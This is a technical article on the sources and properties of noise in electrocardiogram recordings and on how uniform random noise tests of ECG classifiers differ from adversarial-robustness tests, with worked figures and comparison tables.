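# Recording noise in electrocardiograms as a test of classifier robustness, and how it differs from adversarial perturbation

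## ECG classifiers and two meanings of robustness

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a graph of the heart's electrical activity over time. Electrodes on the skin measure the small voltages that arise as the heart muscle contracts and recovers, and doctors read the trace for disturbed rhythms, blocked conduction and signs of a heart attack. Software has long helped with this reading, and much of the newer software consists of neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. A training procedure sets the weights using recordings that cardiologists have labelled.

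Skeletal muscle, mains wiring, electrode movement and the patient's breathing all affect an ECG trace. Any part of the trace that does not come from the heart's electrical activity is called artefact. A program that reads ECGs should still give the right answer when the trace contains a moderate amount of artefact. Engineers call this property robustness, but they use the word for two different quantities. Noise robustness is the probability that the program stays correct when random noise of a stated kind is added to the recording. Adversarial robustness is the share of recordings on which no small change, even one chosen to cause an error, produces a wrong answer.

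### What the trace contains

A lead is a pair of electrodes, or one electrode and a combination of others, and also the voltage trace recorded between them. The usual hospital recording has twelve leads from ten electrodes: three limb leads (I, II and III), three "augmented" limb leads (aVR, aVL and aVF) and six chest leads (V1 to V6). Lead III is lead II minus lead I, and the augmented leads are also simple combinations of I and II, so the other eight leads are enough to rebuild the full set.

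Each normal heartbeat draws the same sequence of shapes. A low hump, the P wave, appears as the upper chambers (atria) activate. The sharp spike of the QRS complex follows when the much larger lower chambers (ventricles) activate; its tallest upward point is the R peak. The T wave, a broader hump, marks the ventricles' recovery. Martinek, Ladrova and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*, give these typical figures:

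| Part of the beat | Height | Duration | Main frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | 0.1–0.2 mV | 60–80 ms | up to 5 Hz |
| QRS complex | about 1 mV | 80–120 ms | 10–20 Hz |
| T wave | 0.1–0.3 mV | 120–160 ms | 0.5–7 Hz |

The frequencies reflect how quickly the voltage changes, so a steep spike contains higher frequencies than a slow hump. Published ranges vary. *Initial Study Using Electrocardiogram for Authentication and Identification* puts the P wave below 10–15 Hz and the QRS complex mainly between 10 and 50 Hz, with heights that sometimes reach 2–3 mV. The ranges probably differ partly because some authors report where the power peaks and others report how far it extends.

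The faint, high-frequency parts of the signal also matter. In *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (2007), Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues report that most of the diagnostic information in adults lies below 100 Hz, though researchers have detected small components as high as 500 Hz. They also explain that keeping only the band from 1 to 30 Hz gives a steady trace with little artefact, but distorts the heart's signal too much for diagnosis. Because filtering cannot simply remove the noise, some of it reaches the person or program reading the trace.

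### One heartbeat, or a whole recording

A neural-network classifier takes an array of numbers and outputs a score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A final step called softmax can turn the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The experiments on ECG noise repeatedly use two kinds of input that differ greatly in size.

The smaller input is a single heartbeat from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which MIT and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital first distributed in 1980. The database holds 48 two-channel recordings from 47 people, each about half an hour long, at 360 samples per second (Moody and Mark, 2005, *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*). Cardiologists reviewed the labels of some 110,000 beats. The compilers picked 25 of the recordings because they contained uncommon arrhythmias, so the mix of beats differs from what a clinic would see.

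Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh (2018), in *ECG Heartbeat Classification*, converted these recordings into a form that many later experiments reuse. They took lead II, resampled it to 125 samples per second, split it into 10-second windows and rescaled each window to run from 0 to 1. They then located the R peaks and, for each one, cut out a segment 1.2 times as long as the median interval between peaks. Each segment is padded with zeros to a fixed length, which is 187 samples in the published version. At 75 beats a minute, the segment fills 120 samples and the padding fills 67. Because of the sampling rate, the data cannot represent frequencies above 62.5 Hz.

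Each beat belongs to one of five classes: N (normal beats, but also beats with bundle branch block, a conduction fault), S (premature beats from above the ventricles), V (beats that start in the ventricles), F (a fusion of a ventricular and a normal beat) and Q (paced or unclassifiable beats). Kachuee and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which slides short sets of weights along the trace, and it reached an average accuracy of 93.4% on 4,079 beats held back from training.

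The larger input comes from the China Physiological Signal Challenge 2018 (CPSC2018), a competition with a public dataset of 6,877 twelve-lead recordings from 11 hospitals, sampled at 500 samples per second. There are nine classes: normal, atrial fibrillation, first-degree atrioventricular block, left and right bundle branch block, premature atrial and premature ventricular contractions, and depression or elevation of the ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave). The labels apply to whole recordings, not individual beats. The data library ECGBench recomputed the recording lengths from the files for its page *China Physiological Signal Challenge 2018* and found a range of 6 to 144 seconds, with a median of 12. Recordings in the premature-beat classes are systematically the longest, so a classifier with access to the length could use it to help guess the class.

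Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, removed the 477 recordings with more than one label from this set, along with the four redundant leads. They padded each remaining recording with zeros to 33,792 time points, about 68 seconds, and truncated the few longer ones. Each input is an 8 by 33,792 array of roughly 270,000 numbers, over 1,400 times as many as in the single heartbeat. In the median recording, more than four fifths of these numbers are padding, and the network uses a mask to ignore them. Ma and Liang trained on 5,905 recordings, compared with 87,554 examples for the single heartbeats, and kept 450 for the final test, 50 from each class.

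### Scores, scaling and noise levels

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the predicted class matches the label. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right) and recall (the share of the class's true members that it finds). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

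Accuracy can hide a failure on a rare class. Only 202 of the 6,877 CPSC2018 recordings have ST elevation as their first label, so a classifier that never gave this answer would lose less than 3 percentage points of accuracy on the full set. For this reason, *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* (Venton, Harris and colleagues, 2021) and other papers report the macro F1 score, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes. Ma and Liang instead repeated examples of the rarer heartbeat classes until all five classes were equally common, in the test set as well. Accuracy on such a test set equals the average of the five recalls, which is a fair way to compare models but a poor estimate of how often a model would be right on a hospital ward.

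Ma and Liang also combine performance on clean and noisy signals in one figure, which they call robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = √(clean accuracy × average accuracy over noise levels from 0 to a chosen maximum)

A model with 95% accuracy on clean signals and an average of 20% under noise would score about 44%. The average under noise is labeled "AUC", for the area under the curve of accuracy against noise level, and is unrelated to AUROC.

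The noise level ε is the largest change a test allows to any one sample of the signal. It has no unit because it applies to the scaled signal. Kachuee and colleagues scaled each 10-second window to the range 0 to 1. For CPSC2018, Ma and Liang divided each lead by its largest absolute value, giving values between −1 and 1. For a trace whose R peaks reach 1.0 mV and whose lowest point is −0.3 mV, ε = 0.1 under the first scaling corresponds to 0.13 mV, as tall as a P wave. Under the second, ε = 0.01 corresponds to 0.01 mV, no more than a tenth of the height of a small P wave.

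Ma and Liang chose those two values of ε as the maxima for the two datasets, but for different reasons. Above 0.1, the heartbeats in one dataset become hardly recognisable to the eye. Above 0.01, the noise in the longer recordings of the other dataset becomes noticeable. Scores at the two maxima are therefore not comparable.

Scaling also makes the relative size of ε depend on recording noise. If an electrode slips and leaves a 5 mV spike in a recording, dividing by the maximum shrinks every 1 mV QRS complex to 0.2. The same ε is then five times as large relative to the heartbeats as it would be without the spike.

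Engineers more often describe noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power)

Power usually means the average of the squared sample values. At an SNR of 0 dB, the signal and noise have equal power; at 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB a tenth. Because SNR compares averages, a brief, large disturbance and faint, continuous noise can have the same SNR, whereas ε limits the change to every sample.

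The formula doesn't specify how to calculate signal power. Some papers include the trace's average offset from zero, some subtract it first, and others use the height of the QRS complexes. The choice matters most for signals scaled to 0–1, whose average is well above zero. If such a signal has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.03, its power is 0.12 with the offset and 0.03 without it, so the same noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio 6 dB higher when the offset is included.

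### The two definitions

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, f(x) is the classifier's predicted label, and δ is what a test adds to the signal, with one number for each sample of the signal. Both definitions take x from a test set, but they differ in how δ is produced.

| | Noise robustness | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Probability that f(x + δ) = y, with δ drawn from a stated distribution | Probability that f(x + δ) = y for every δ that changes no sample by more than ε |
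| What is left to chance | The input and the noise | The input only |
| Value for a single input | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| How researchers estimate it | Classify many noisy copies and count the correct answers | Search for a δ that causes an error |

The left-hand column follows the definition of probabilistic robustness in *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image classifiers. The right-hand column follows *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which also studies images and calls the left-hand quantity corruption robustness. Ford and colleagues define both quantities using the error set, which contains all the points the classifier gets wrong. Noise robustness is the chance that a noisy input falls outside this set. Adversarial robustness is the chance that a clean input lies farther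 than ε from the nearest point in the set. A clean input that the classifier gets wrong is in the error set, so it counts as a failure.

A trace with only two samples can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper, with the first sample giving the horizontal position and the second the vertical. The decision boundary is the line where the scores of the right class and a wrong class tie, and beyond it the classifier's answer is wrong. A square around the dot, reaching ε to the left and right and ε up and down, contains every change that the noise level permits. Uniform noise, which gives all values from −ε to +ε the same chance, scatters noisy copies of the trace evenly over the square. If the boundary cuts off one corner, crossing two sides a quarter of their length from that corner, it removes 1/32 of the square's area. About 97% of the noisy copies then get the right answer, so noise robustness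 for this input is 0.97. Adversarial robustness is 0, because the square contains at least one point on the wrong side of the boundary.

The two estimates also have different kinds of error. Counting mistakes on noisy copies gives a figure with ordinary sampling error. If 1,000 random copies produce no mistake, one can be about 95% confident that the true error rate for that input is below 0.3%. Some researchers set a tolerance κ and call an input robust if its error probability stays below κ, but *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that no finite number of samples can verify this with certainty. The search for a harmful δ usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the signal in the direction that raises the classifier's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Finding a harmful δ proves that the input is not robust, but a better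 search might succeed where PGD fails, so the adversarial robustness that papers report from such attacks is an upper bound.

Both definitions assume that the added noise leaves the correct label unchanged. Ford and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for images. For an ECG, it holds while the noise is small but fails once the noise hides a P wave, because several diagnoses depend on whether the P wave is present. Noise robustness can also be measured only for a specified noise distribution. The same classifier can score differently under uniform noise and recorded muscle activity of equal power, so its score is useful to a hospital only if the test noise resembles the noise that real electrodes pick up.

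## Where noise in an ECG recording comes from

An ECG recorder amplifies the voltage difference between two inputs by a factor of several hundred. The heart supplies about 1 mV of that difference at the peak of a QRS complex. The recorder also amplifies any other voltage difference between the electrodes, which then appears in the trace. Huhta and Webster (1973), in *60-Hz Interference in Electrocardiography*, found that interference below 1% of the heart's signal, or about 10 µV (0.01 mV), does not noticeably spoil a recording. Mains hum can reach twenty times that limit, and stretching the skin under an electrode can produce a voltage five hundred times the limit.

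An artefact at one electrode appears in every lead calculated from that electrode. Lead I is the voltage at the left arm minus the voltage at the right arm, lead II is left leg minus right arm, and lead III is left leg minus left arm. Each augmented lead compares one of these three electrodes with the average of the other two, and each chest lead compares one chest electrode with the average of all three. A 3 mV disturbance at the right-arm electrode therefore appears at 3 mV in leads I, II and aVR, 1.5 mV in aVL and aVF, 1 mV in all six chest leads, and not at all in lead III. The same disturbance at the V3 electrode appears only in lead V3. The tenth electrode, on the right leg, is not used to calculate any lead, but it ties the body's voltage to the amplifier's reference, so a fault there can disturb all twelve leads.

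### Power-line interference

Mains wiring can affect a recording without touching the patient, because a live wire and the body, separated by air, form a weak capacitor. The alternating voltage in the wire drives an alternating current through the body to ground. The electrode cables pick up current in the same way. The engineering paper *High Quality Recording of Bioelectric Events* gives typical peak-to-peak values of 0.5 µA through the body and 10 nA in each cable, and reports that body currents ten times as large are common.

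These currents do no harm until they cross a resistance, where they produce a voltage. The largest resistance on their way is the contact between electrode and skin, typically about 20 kΩ at 50 Hz. (For alternating current, engineers speak of impedance.) The current in cable A crosses the contact of electrode A, the current in cable B crosses the contact of electrode B, and the amplifier receives the difference:

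hum = (current A × impedance A) − (current B × impedance B)

If the two products are equal, they cancel and add no hum to the trace. In practice they are rarely equal, because one electrode has drier gel or sits on less well-prepared skin. With a mean current of 10 nA, a mean impedance of 20 kΩ, and a 50% difference in each between the two sides, the hum is 200 µV (0.2 mV), the height of a large P wave.

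The current through the body causes hum less directly. It leaves through the right-leg electrode, and 0.5 µA across 20 kΩ raises the voltage of the whole body by 10 mV. All the electrodes rise together, and an ideal amplifier would cancel this common-mode voltage. However, each electrode contact forms a voltage divider with its amplifier input, so an electrode with poor contact passes on slightly less of the voltage. With an amplifier input impedance of 20 MΩ and the same 50% mismatches, 10 mV on the body leaves 10 µV in the trace, which is just tolerable. Some multichannel machines allow a common-mode voltage of about 200 mV, which would leave 200 µV. Many recorders have a "driven right leg" circuit, which feeds an inverted copy of the common-mode voltage back into the patient through the right-leg electrode. This usually cuts the voltage by 10 to 50 dB, a factor of about 3 to 300.

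Mains current also creates an alternating magnetic field, which induces a voltage in any conducting loop. Two electrode cables and the body between them form such a loop, and the voltage grows with its area. Huhta and Webster measured about 120 µV per square metre in their setting, so a loop of roughly 30 by 30 cm reached their 10 µV limit. Twisting the cables together and running them close to the body shrinks the loop. With the loop at right angles to the floor, they also picked up a 180 Hz oscillation, the third harmonic of the mains frequency.

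Hum appears in the trace as a regular ripple of the same height during and between beats. It is strongest in the leads that share the worst electrode. It thickens the line, which hides P waves and small notches in the QRS complex. Its regularity makes it the easiest artefact to recognise.

### EMG interference

Skeletal muscle, like heart muscle, contracts in response to electrical impulses, and electrodes on the skin pick up the impulses from both. Many skeletal muscle fibres fire at slightly different moments, so their impulses add up to a rapid, irregular jitter. Shivering, tremor, coughing, gripping the bed rail and shifting position all produce it, and a tense patient produces it continuously.

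Electromyogram (EMG) noise in an ECG comes from the patient's muscles, and power-line interference comes from the mains supply, although poor electrode contact or faulty grounding lets more of it in. Ma and Liang mistakenly give both as examples of noise that originates in the recording device. The equipment does add some noise, but *High Quality Recording of Bioelectric Events* puts the noise of a typical electrode at only several microvolts, less than a hundredth of the amplitude of a QRS complex. A better amplifier does not remove the muscle noise caused by shivering. Making the patient comfortable helps, though *Enhancing AI-Based ECG Delineation with Deep Learning Denoising Techniques* (2026) notes that it rarely removes the interference completely.

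EMG interference, the electrical noise from muscles, spans a wide frequency band. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026), a guide to recording the brain's activity from the scalp, gives a range of 20 to 300 Hz and beyond for noise from face, neck and scalp muscles. In *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography*, Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2023) used noise at 12–50 Hz and 100–150 Hz to simulate muscle activity in ECGs, and noise at 3–12 Hz to simulate tremor. The lower frequencies of muscle noise overlap the main frequencies of the QRS complex.

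The size of the jitter from muscle activity depends on how hard the muscle works and how close it is to an electrode. In *Reducing skin potential motion artefact by skin abrasion*, Burbank and Webster (1978) asked a subject to tense the chest muscles while electrodes recorded from the breastbone and the side of the chest. The jitter was visible, but the R peaks still stood out clearly. They had chosen these sites to keep muscle signals small, so electrodes directly over a large muscle would pick up more jitter. Because each electrode sits near different muscles, the jitter differs from one lead to the next. For example, a trembling right arm disturbs leads I and II but has little effect on lead III.

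Muscle (EMG) interference obscures P waves and T waves most because they are much smaller than the QRS complex. It can also imitate an arrhythmia. A rhythmic tremor at 3–12 Hz can look very similar to atrial flutter, in which the atria activate about 300 times a minute and produce a 5 Hz sawtooth between the QRS complexes.

### Electrode motion artefact

The outer layer of the skin, the epidermis, has a voltage of around 10 mV between its inner and outer surfaces. An electrode on the skin records the heart's signal plus this voltage. The recorder removes constant offsets, but stretching or pressing the skin changes the voltage, and this change appears in the recording as noise.

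Burbank and Webster measured the effect of stretching the skin by taping weights of up to 1 kg to the forearm so that they pulled on a square of skin 25 mm wide. The voltage under the electrode changed by 5 to 10 mV, several times the height of a QRS complex. The average change in voltage was 105%, while the change in the skin's impedance, measured at the same time, was statistically indistinguishable from zero and almost certainly below 8%. Stretching therefore acts mainly on the skin's own voltage source. Later descriptions, such as the one in *A Human ECG Identification System Based on Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition*, often attribute the voltage change to a change in impedance.

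A further experiment supports Burbank and Webster's account. If the epidermis acts as a battery with a high internal resistance, a conducting path through the skin should short-circuit it. When they pricked the skin under the electrode ten times, to a depth of 0.5 mm, the artefact fell from 5–10 mV to less than 0.2 mV. During treadmill exercise, they recorded from pricked and intact sites at the same time, and the artefact at the intact sites was often taller than the R wave.

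The artefact is also smaller if the skin was stretched recently. Burbank and Webster fitted the skin's recovery with a time constant of 26 seconds. By their equation, a stretch after 10 seconds of rest produces about a third of the maximum artefact, and a stretch after a minute produces about 90%. They had no satisfactory explanation for why recovery was so slow.

Movement can also disturb the electrode itself. Metal in contact with a salty gel produces a voltage, which *Biometric Recognition*, a review of ECG recording methods, puts at up to about 1 V. Movement changes the ion concentration that sets this voltage. Electrodes with the metal set back behind a layer of paste are much less sensitive to this. Martinek and colleagues give 200–300 mV for the artefact from electrode movement, at least twenty times the 5–10 mV from skin stretch. Huhta and Webster reported that most amplifiers of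 their day could handle a constant 100 mV without overloading, so a swing of 200 mV would have driven many of them off scale. The 200–300 mV figure probably describes the steady offset at an electrode or the moment when one comes loose, and 5–10 mV is the better guide to ordinary movement.

Motion artefact appears as sudden swings and shifts in the signal. *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis*, a review, and *A Human ECG Identification System* both place it between 1 and 10 Hz. Khunte and colleagues instead represented it with noise at 50–100 Hz. A very abrupt jump does contain frequencies that high, but a band that starts at 50 Hz leaves out the broad swings that look like heartbeats. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, a collection of recorded noise for testing ECG software, describes electrode motion as generally the most troublesome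 artefact because it can look like ectopic beats, which start outside the heart's normal pacemaker. For example, a premature ventricular beat is a wide, tall deflection with no P wave before it, and a tug on an electrode can produce the same shape. Comparing leads helps somewhat in telling them apart, since a real beat appears in nearly every lead, while a tug on one chest electrode appears in only one.

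### Baseline wander

The flat line between heartbeats is called the baseline, and in many recordings it rises and falls slowly. Breathing is the most regular cause. As the chest expands, its electrical impedance changes and the electrodes move with the skin. *Computational Diagnostic Techniques* puts the resulting drift at about 15% of the ECG's peak-to-peak height, with a frequency of 0.15 to 0.3 Hz, or 9 to 18 breaths a minute. For a trace that runs from −0.3 to 1.0 mV, the drift is about 0.2 mV.

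Sweat has a slower and larger effect. Burbank and Webster report that the skin's voltage typically varies by 15 mV during sweating. Changes in electrode contact, temperature and posture add to the drift. *A Human ECG Identification System* states that the drift can be several times larger than the QRS complex, at frequencies below 1 Hz. Coughing and deep breathing mostly disturb the chest leads, and arm or leg movements mostly disturb the limb leads.

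Drift matters most for the ST segment, whose height helps to reveal a heart attack. Doctors judge that height against the baseline just before the beat, in steps of about 0.1 mV. Drift from ordinary breathing is too slow to change the measurement much within one beat. A drift of 0.2 mV from trough to peak at 0.25 Hz changes by at most 0.016 mV in a tenth of a second. A 3 mV drift at the same frequency can change by up to 0.24 mV in that time, which is enough to create or hide an ST abnormality.

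### Lost contact and saturation

As an electrode dries out or peels off, its impedance and the hum both rise. Huhta and Webster cite impedances of up to 100 kΩ and measured a current of 6 nA in an unshielded cable under poor conditions. That current through 100 kΩ produces 0.6 mV of hum, more than half the height of a QRS complex. When contact fails completely, the trace often becomes a straight line, the usual sign of signal loss in *Assessing Electrocardiogram and Respiratory Signal Quality of a Wearable Device (SensEcho)*. A brief loss of contact produces a sharp spike, which EEG specialists call an electrode pop.

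Saturation occurs when the input exceeds the range of the amplifier or analogue-to-digital converter, and the output stays at its limit. Large baseline wander can push the trace so close to that limit that the recorder cuts off the tops of the R waves, according to *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025).

Recovery from a large jump is slow because a recorder that preserves slow changes also preserves the after-effects of the jump. Huhta and Webster's amplifier had a time constant of 3.3 seconds, so after a jump of 5 mV the trace would take about 13 seconds to return to within 0.1 mV of its proper level. That is longer than a standard ten-second hospital recording, and they fitted a switch to reset the baseline by hand. *Design of a Noval Wearable ECG Monitoring Device* (2025) shows this sequence in a person starting to exercise, with a spike in all leads at once, then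 sharp oscillations and drift, then a gradual return.

A flat stretch in the recording hides the heart's signal and can look like a pause in the heartbeat. Losing one chest electrode flattens or distorts one lead, while losing a limb electrode affects most of the twelve leads, in the proportions worked out above.

### What filters remove, and what they damage

Filters weaken a signal within a chosen range of frequencies. A high-pass filter removes slow changes below its cutoff, a low-pass filter removes fast changes above its cutoff, and a notch filter removes a narrow band around a single frequency. They work well only when the artefact and the heartbeat occupy different frequencies.

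Baseline wander, the slow drift of the recording, is the noise easiest to separate from the heartbeat by frequency. A regular heartbeat contains no frequency below the heart rate, and rates under 40 beats a minute (0.67 Hz) are uncommon, so a high-pass filter at about 0.5 Hz should remove most of the drift. Rhythm monitors once widely used that setting, but Kligfield and colleagues warn that in a traditional analogue filter it can shift the ST segment and create the appearance of disease.

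A high-pass filter that removes baseline drift can also distort the ST segment. The simplest such filter subtracts a running average of the recent past from the trace. With a 0.5 Hz cutoff, the average covers roughly the last third of a second. A triangular QRS complex 1 mV high and 100 ms wide raises this average by about 0.13 mV. The filter keeps subtracting that amount after the QRS complex ends, so the ST segment comes out about 0.13 mV too low, even if the heart is healthy. With a 0.05 Hz cutoff, the average covers about three seconds and the error shrinks to about 0.015 mV, but respiratory drift stays in the trace.

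Digital processing avoids most of this trade-off. Software can run the filter forwards and then backwards over a stored recording, which lowers the baseline before the QRS complex and the ST segment after it by the same amount and so preserves their relative height. The standards that Kligfield and colleagues endorse set the cutoff at 0.05 Hz for ordinary filters and allow up to 0.67 Hz for digital filters that shift no frequency component in time. *Comprehensive Signal Quality Evaluation of a Wearable Textile ECG Garment* (2025) reports using a forward and backward filter at 0.67 Hz and cautions that higher cutoffs can distort ST abnormalities. Because the backward pass starts at the end of the recording, a live monitor can use it only with a delay.

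Low-pass filters reduce muscle (EMG) noise only above their cutoff. Kligfield and colleagues recommend a cutoff of at least 150 Hz for adults and 250 Hz for children, which leaves much of the muscle noise in place. A 40 Hz cutoff gives a far cleaner trace but flattens the R peaks and smooths away small notches. They consider amplitudes measured from such a trace invalid for diagnosis and want machines to warn the user whenever this setting is on.

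A notch filter at 50 or 60 Hz removes most of the hum, but it also removes any part of the QRS complex at that frequency and can leave a short ripple after each sharp spike. Harmonics need separate treatment. In countries with 50 Hz mains, the third harmonic falls at 150 Hz, at the edge of the recommended band. Huhta and Webster considered 60 Hz filters unnecessary except in extreme conditions, since good electrode contact and sensible cabling remove the cause. They wanted any use of a filter noted on the record to prevent misdiagnosis.

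None of the three kinds of filter can cleanly remove electrode motion artefacts, because their band of 1 to 10 Hz covers most of the P and T waves and reaches the lower edge of the QRS complex. A high-pass filter at 10 Hz would remove both waves along with the artefact. *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (2025) similarly treats drift, hum and small muscle artefacts as removable, and counts a segment as noisy only if it contains large muscle or motion artefacts. Separating motion from heartbeat requires information that a single trace lacks, such as a second lead or an accelerometer recording of the movement.

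Recorders also reduce noise by aligning the normal beats in a recording and combining them into one average or median beat per lead. Random noise differs from beat to beat, so it largely cancels. Kligfield and colleagues cite work in which the remaining noise fell below 5 µV. The combined beat is suitable for measuring height and duration, but it discards the rhythm, including isolated premature beats that a classifier may have to find.

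Researchers preparing ECG data for software often filter it more heavily than the diagnostic standards allow. In *Assessing Electrocardiogram Quality*, Monteiro, Dias and Gamboa kept only 1 to 45 Hz before adding noise. The loss hardly matters for recognising types of noise, which was their purpose, but the same filter could remove part of the evidence a classifier needs to detect ST elevation.

| Artefact | Typical size | Main frequencies | Shape in time | What it hides or imitates | Effect of standard filters |
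|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-line interference | About 0.2 mV with poorly matched electrodes | 50 or 60 Hz and harmonics | Steady ripple | Hides P waves and QRS notches | Notch removes most of it, with slight damage to the QRS complex |
| EMG interference | Usually below the R wave | About 20–300 Hz; tremor 3–12 Hz | Irregular bursts, or continuous in a tense patient | Hides P and T waves; tremor imitates atrial flutter | Low-pass removes only the part above the cutoff |
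| Electrode motion artefact | 5–10 mV | 1–10 Hz | Sudden swings and shifts | Imitates ectopic beats | Survives |
| Baseline wander | About 0.2 mV from breathing; sometimes several mV | Mostly below 0.5 Hz | Slow drift | Distorts the ST segment | High-pass removes most of it; an analogue filter at 0.5 Hz shifts the ST segment |
| Lost contact or saturation | Up to the recorder's limit | No typical band | Spike or jump, then a flat line or slow return | Hides whole beats; imitates a pause | Cannot restore the signal |

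## Uniform random noise as a stand-in for recording noise

To test a classifier against a particular artefact, a researcher needs recordings of it or a believable imitation. Many use something simpler and add random numbers to a clean ECG. A computer draws one number for every sample of the signal, each with equal probability from the range −ε to +ε and independently of the others:

noisy sample = clean sample + n, with n drawn evenly from −ε to +ε

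The researcher measures accuracy on the noisy copies, then repeats the test with a larger ε.

Ma and Liang ran this test alongside two adversarial attacks because they considered random white noises "more like the natural noises in ECG signals", such as EMG and power-line interference. Adversarial perturbations don't arise during recording, so uniform noise can be more natural than they are and still poorly imitate the muscle noise from a trembling arm.

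Uniform noise never exceeds ε, so it covers exactly the range of changes allowed in an attack with the same ε. One graph can therefore show accuracy under both random noise and attack, with ε on the horizontal axis.

Some recent work still uses white noise in this way. *Enhancing AI-Based ECG Delineation with Deep Learning Denoising Techniques* applies the label "white noise" to both muscle activity and interference from nearby devices and power lines, on the grounds that all of it is broadband and irregular. That description suits muscle noise fairly well, but power line interference is narrowband and regular.

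### Variance and spectrum

Positive and negative values are equally likely, so uniform noise averages zero. Its power is its variance, the average of n² over the range:

variance = (1/2ε) × ∫ n² dn, from −ε to ε = (1/2ε) × (2ε³/3) = ε²/3

The square root of the variance, the root-mean-square (RMS) value, is ε/√3, or about 0.58ε.

Uniform noise at Ma and Liang's maximum for single heartbeats, ε = 0.1 or about 0.13 mV, has an RMS value of 0.075 mV. If the scaled signal has a variance of 0.03, the SNR is 9.5 dB. For CPSC2018, their maximum of ε = 0.01 corresponds to an RMS value of about 6 µV when the R peak is 1 mV high. A typical electrode already adds several microvolts of noise, so random noise at this level barely tests a classifier. Ma and Liang also tried much larger random noise on that dataset, with ε up to at least 0.3.

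The spectrum shows how the power divides among frequencies. The power at frequency f is the sum of the products of every pair of noise samples, including each sample paired with itself, with each product weighted by a cosine that depends on f and the time between the two samples. Products of different samples average zero because the samples are independent. Only the products of each sample with itself remain, and their weight is cos(0) = 1 for any f, so the average power is the same at every frequency.

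A recording with 500 samples a second can represent frequencies up to 250 Hz, so the share of the noise power in any band is the band's width divided by 250 Hz. At 125 samples a second, the sampling rate of the single-heartbeat recordings, the divisor is 62.5 Hz.

| Band | Share of power at 500 samples/s | Share of power at 125 samples/s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 Hz (baseline wander) | 0.2% | 0.8% |
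| 5–15 Hz (much of the QRS complex) | 4% | 16% |
| Above 40 Hz | 84% | 36% |
| Above 150 Hz | 40% | none |

The same ε thus puts four times as much power into the QRS band of a single heartbeat as into the QRS band of a CPSC2018 recording. If two papers use different sampling rates, their reported accuracies under uniform noise of ε = 0.05 may come from tests of quite different difficulty.

Unlike uniform noise, mains hum has all its power at 50 Hz. A sine wave of height A has power A²/2, so it matches the power of uniform noise when A = 0.82ε. With ε = 0.13 mV, this is a hum of 0.21 mV from trough to peak, close to the 0.2 mV that poorly matched electrodes produce. Fourier analysis separates a ten-second recording at 500 samples a second into 2,500 frequencies, and uniform noise puts an average of 0.04% of its power into each. A notch filter that blocks 49 to 51 Hz would remove all of the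 hum but only 0.8% of the uniform noise.

### Comparison with each artefact

Recorded noise can differ from other noise in its pattern over time, its pattern across leads and its typical spread of values, as well as in its spectrum.

Samples of uniform noise are independent of one another, so the noise is white, whereas baseline drift is strongly correlated in time. For a drift of 0.25 Hz, the correlation between values a tenth of a second apart is 0.99. A classifier can therefore reduce uniform noise by averaging neighbouring samples, but not drift. At 500 samples a second, averaging 20 samples, which span 40 ms, reduces the RMS of white noise to 1/√20, or 22%, of its original value and leaves the drift almost unchanged. A convolutional network whose first layer smooths the trace gets this protection against white noise without having trained on it.

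Uniform noise has the same strength throughout a recording, whereas EMG interference and electrode motion artefacts often come in bursts. If a burst fills one second of a ten-second recording and has the same total power as continuous noise, its RMS value during that second is √10, or 3.2, times as high. Continuous noise of 0.1 mV then becomes a burst of 0.32 mV, which obscures the P and T waves of one beat and leaves the others clean. This is a mild problem for detecting atrial fibrillation, which affects the whole recording, but a serious one for detecting a premature beat if the only one falls within the burst.

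Adding independent uniform noise to each lead breaks the rule that lead III equals lead II minus lead I, which real electrode noise obeys. If the noise on each lead lies between −ε and ε, the mismatch has a variance of 3 × ε²/3 = ε², so it is typically about as large as ε. Ma and Liang's eight-lead input avoids this mismatch. However, a network can still compare the eight leads and average out independent noise, whereas a loose right-arm electrode disturbs most leads at once.

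Uniform noise never exceeds 1.73 times its RMS value, whereas an electrode motion artefact stays near zero for most of a recording and then jumps by several millivolts. A test with uniform noise can include such a jump only if the noise bound ε is so large that the noise obscures the whole trace.

| Noise | Spectrum | Neighbouring samples | Strength over time | Across leads | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
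| Uniform noise | Flat | Unrelated | Constant | Unrelated | Even from −ε to +ε |
| Electrode and quantisation noise | Roughly flat | Almost unrelated | Constant | Partly shared | Bell-shaped for electrodes, even for quantisation |
| EMG interference | Broad, about 20–300 Hz; tremor 3–12 Hz | Weakly related | Bursts, or constant in a tense patient | Shared by leads with a common electrode | Roughly bell-shaped within a burst |
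| Power-line interference | 50 or 60 Hz and harmonics | Repeat every cycle | Mostly constant | Same frequency, different heights | Mostly near the two extremes |
| Baseline wander | Mostly below 0.5 Hz | Almost equal | Continuous, changing with breathing and posture | Shared by leads with a common electrode | A slow swing, sometimes of several mV |
| Electrode motion artefact | 1–10 Hz | Strongly related | Sudden and rare | Shared by leads with a common electrode | Mostly near zero, with rare jumps of 5–10 mV |

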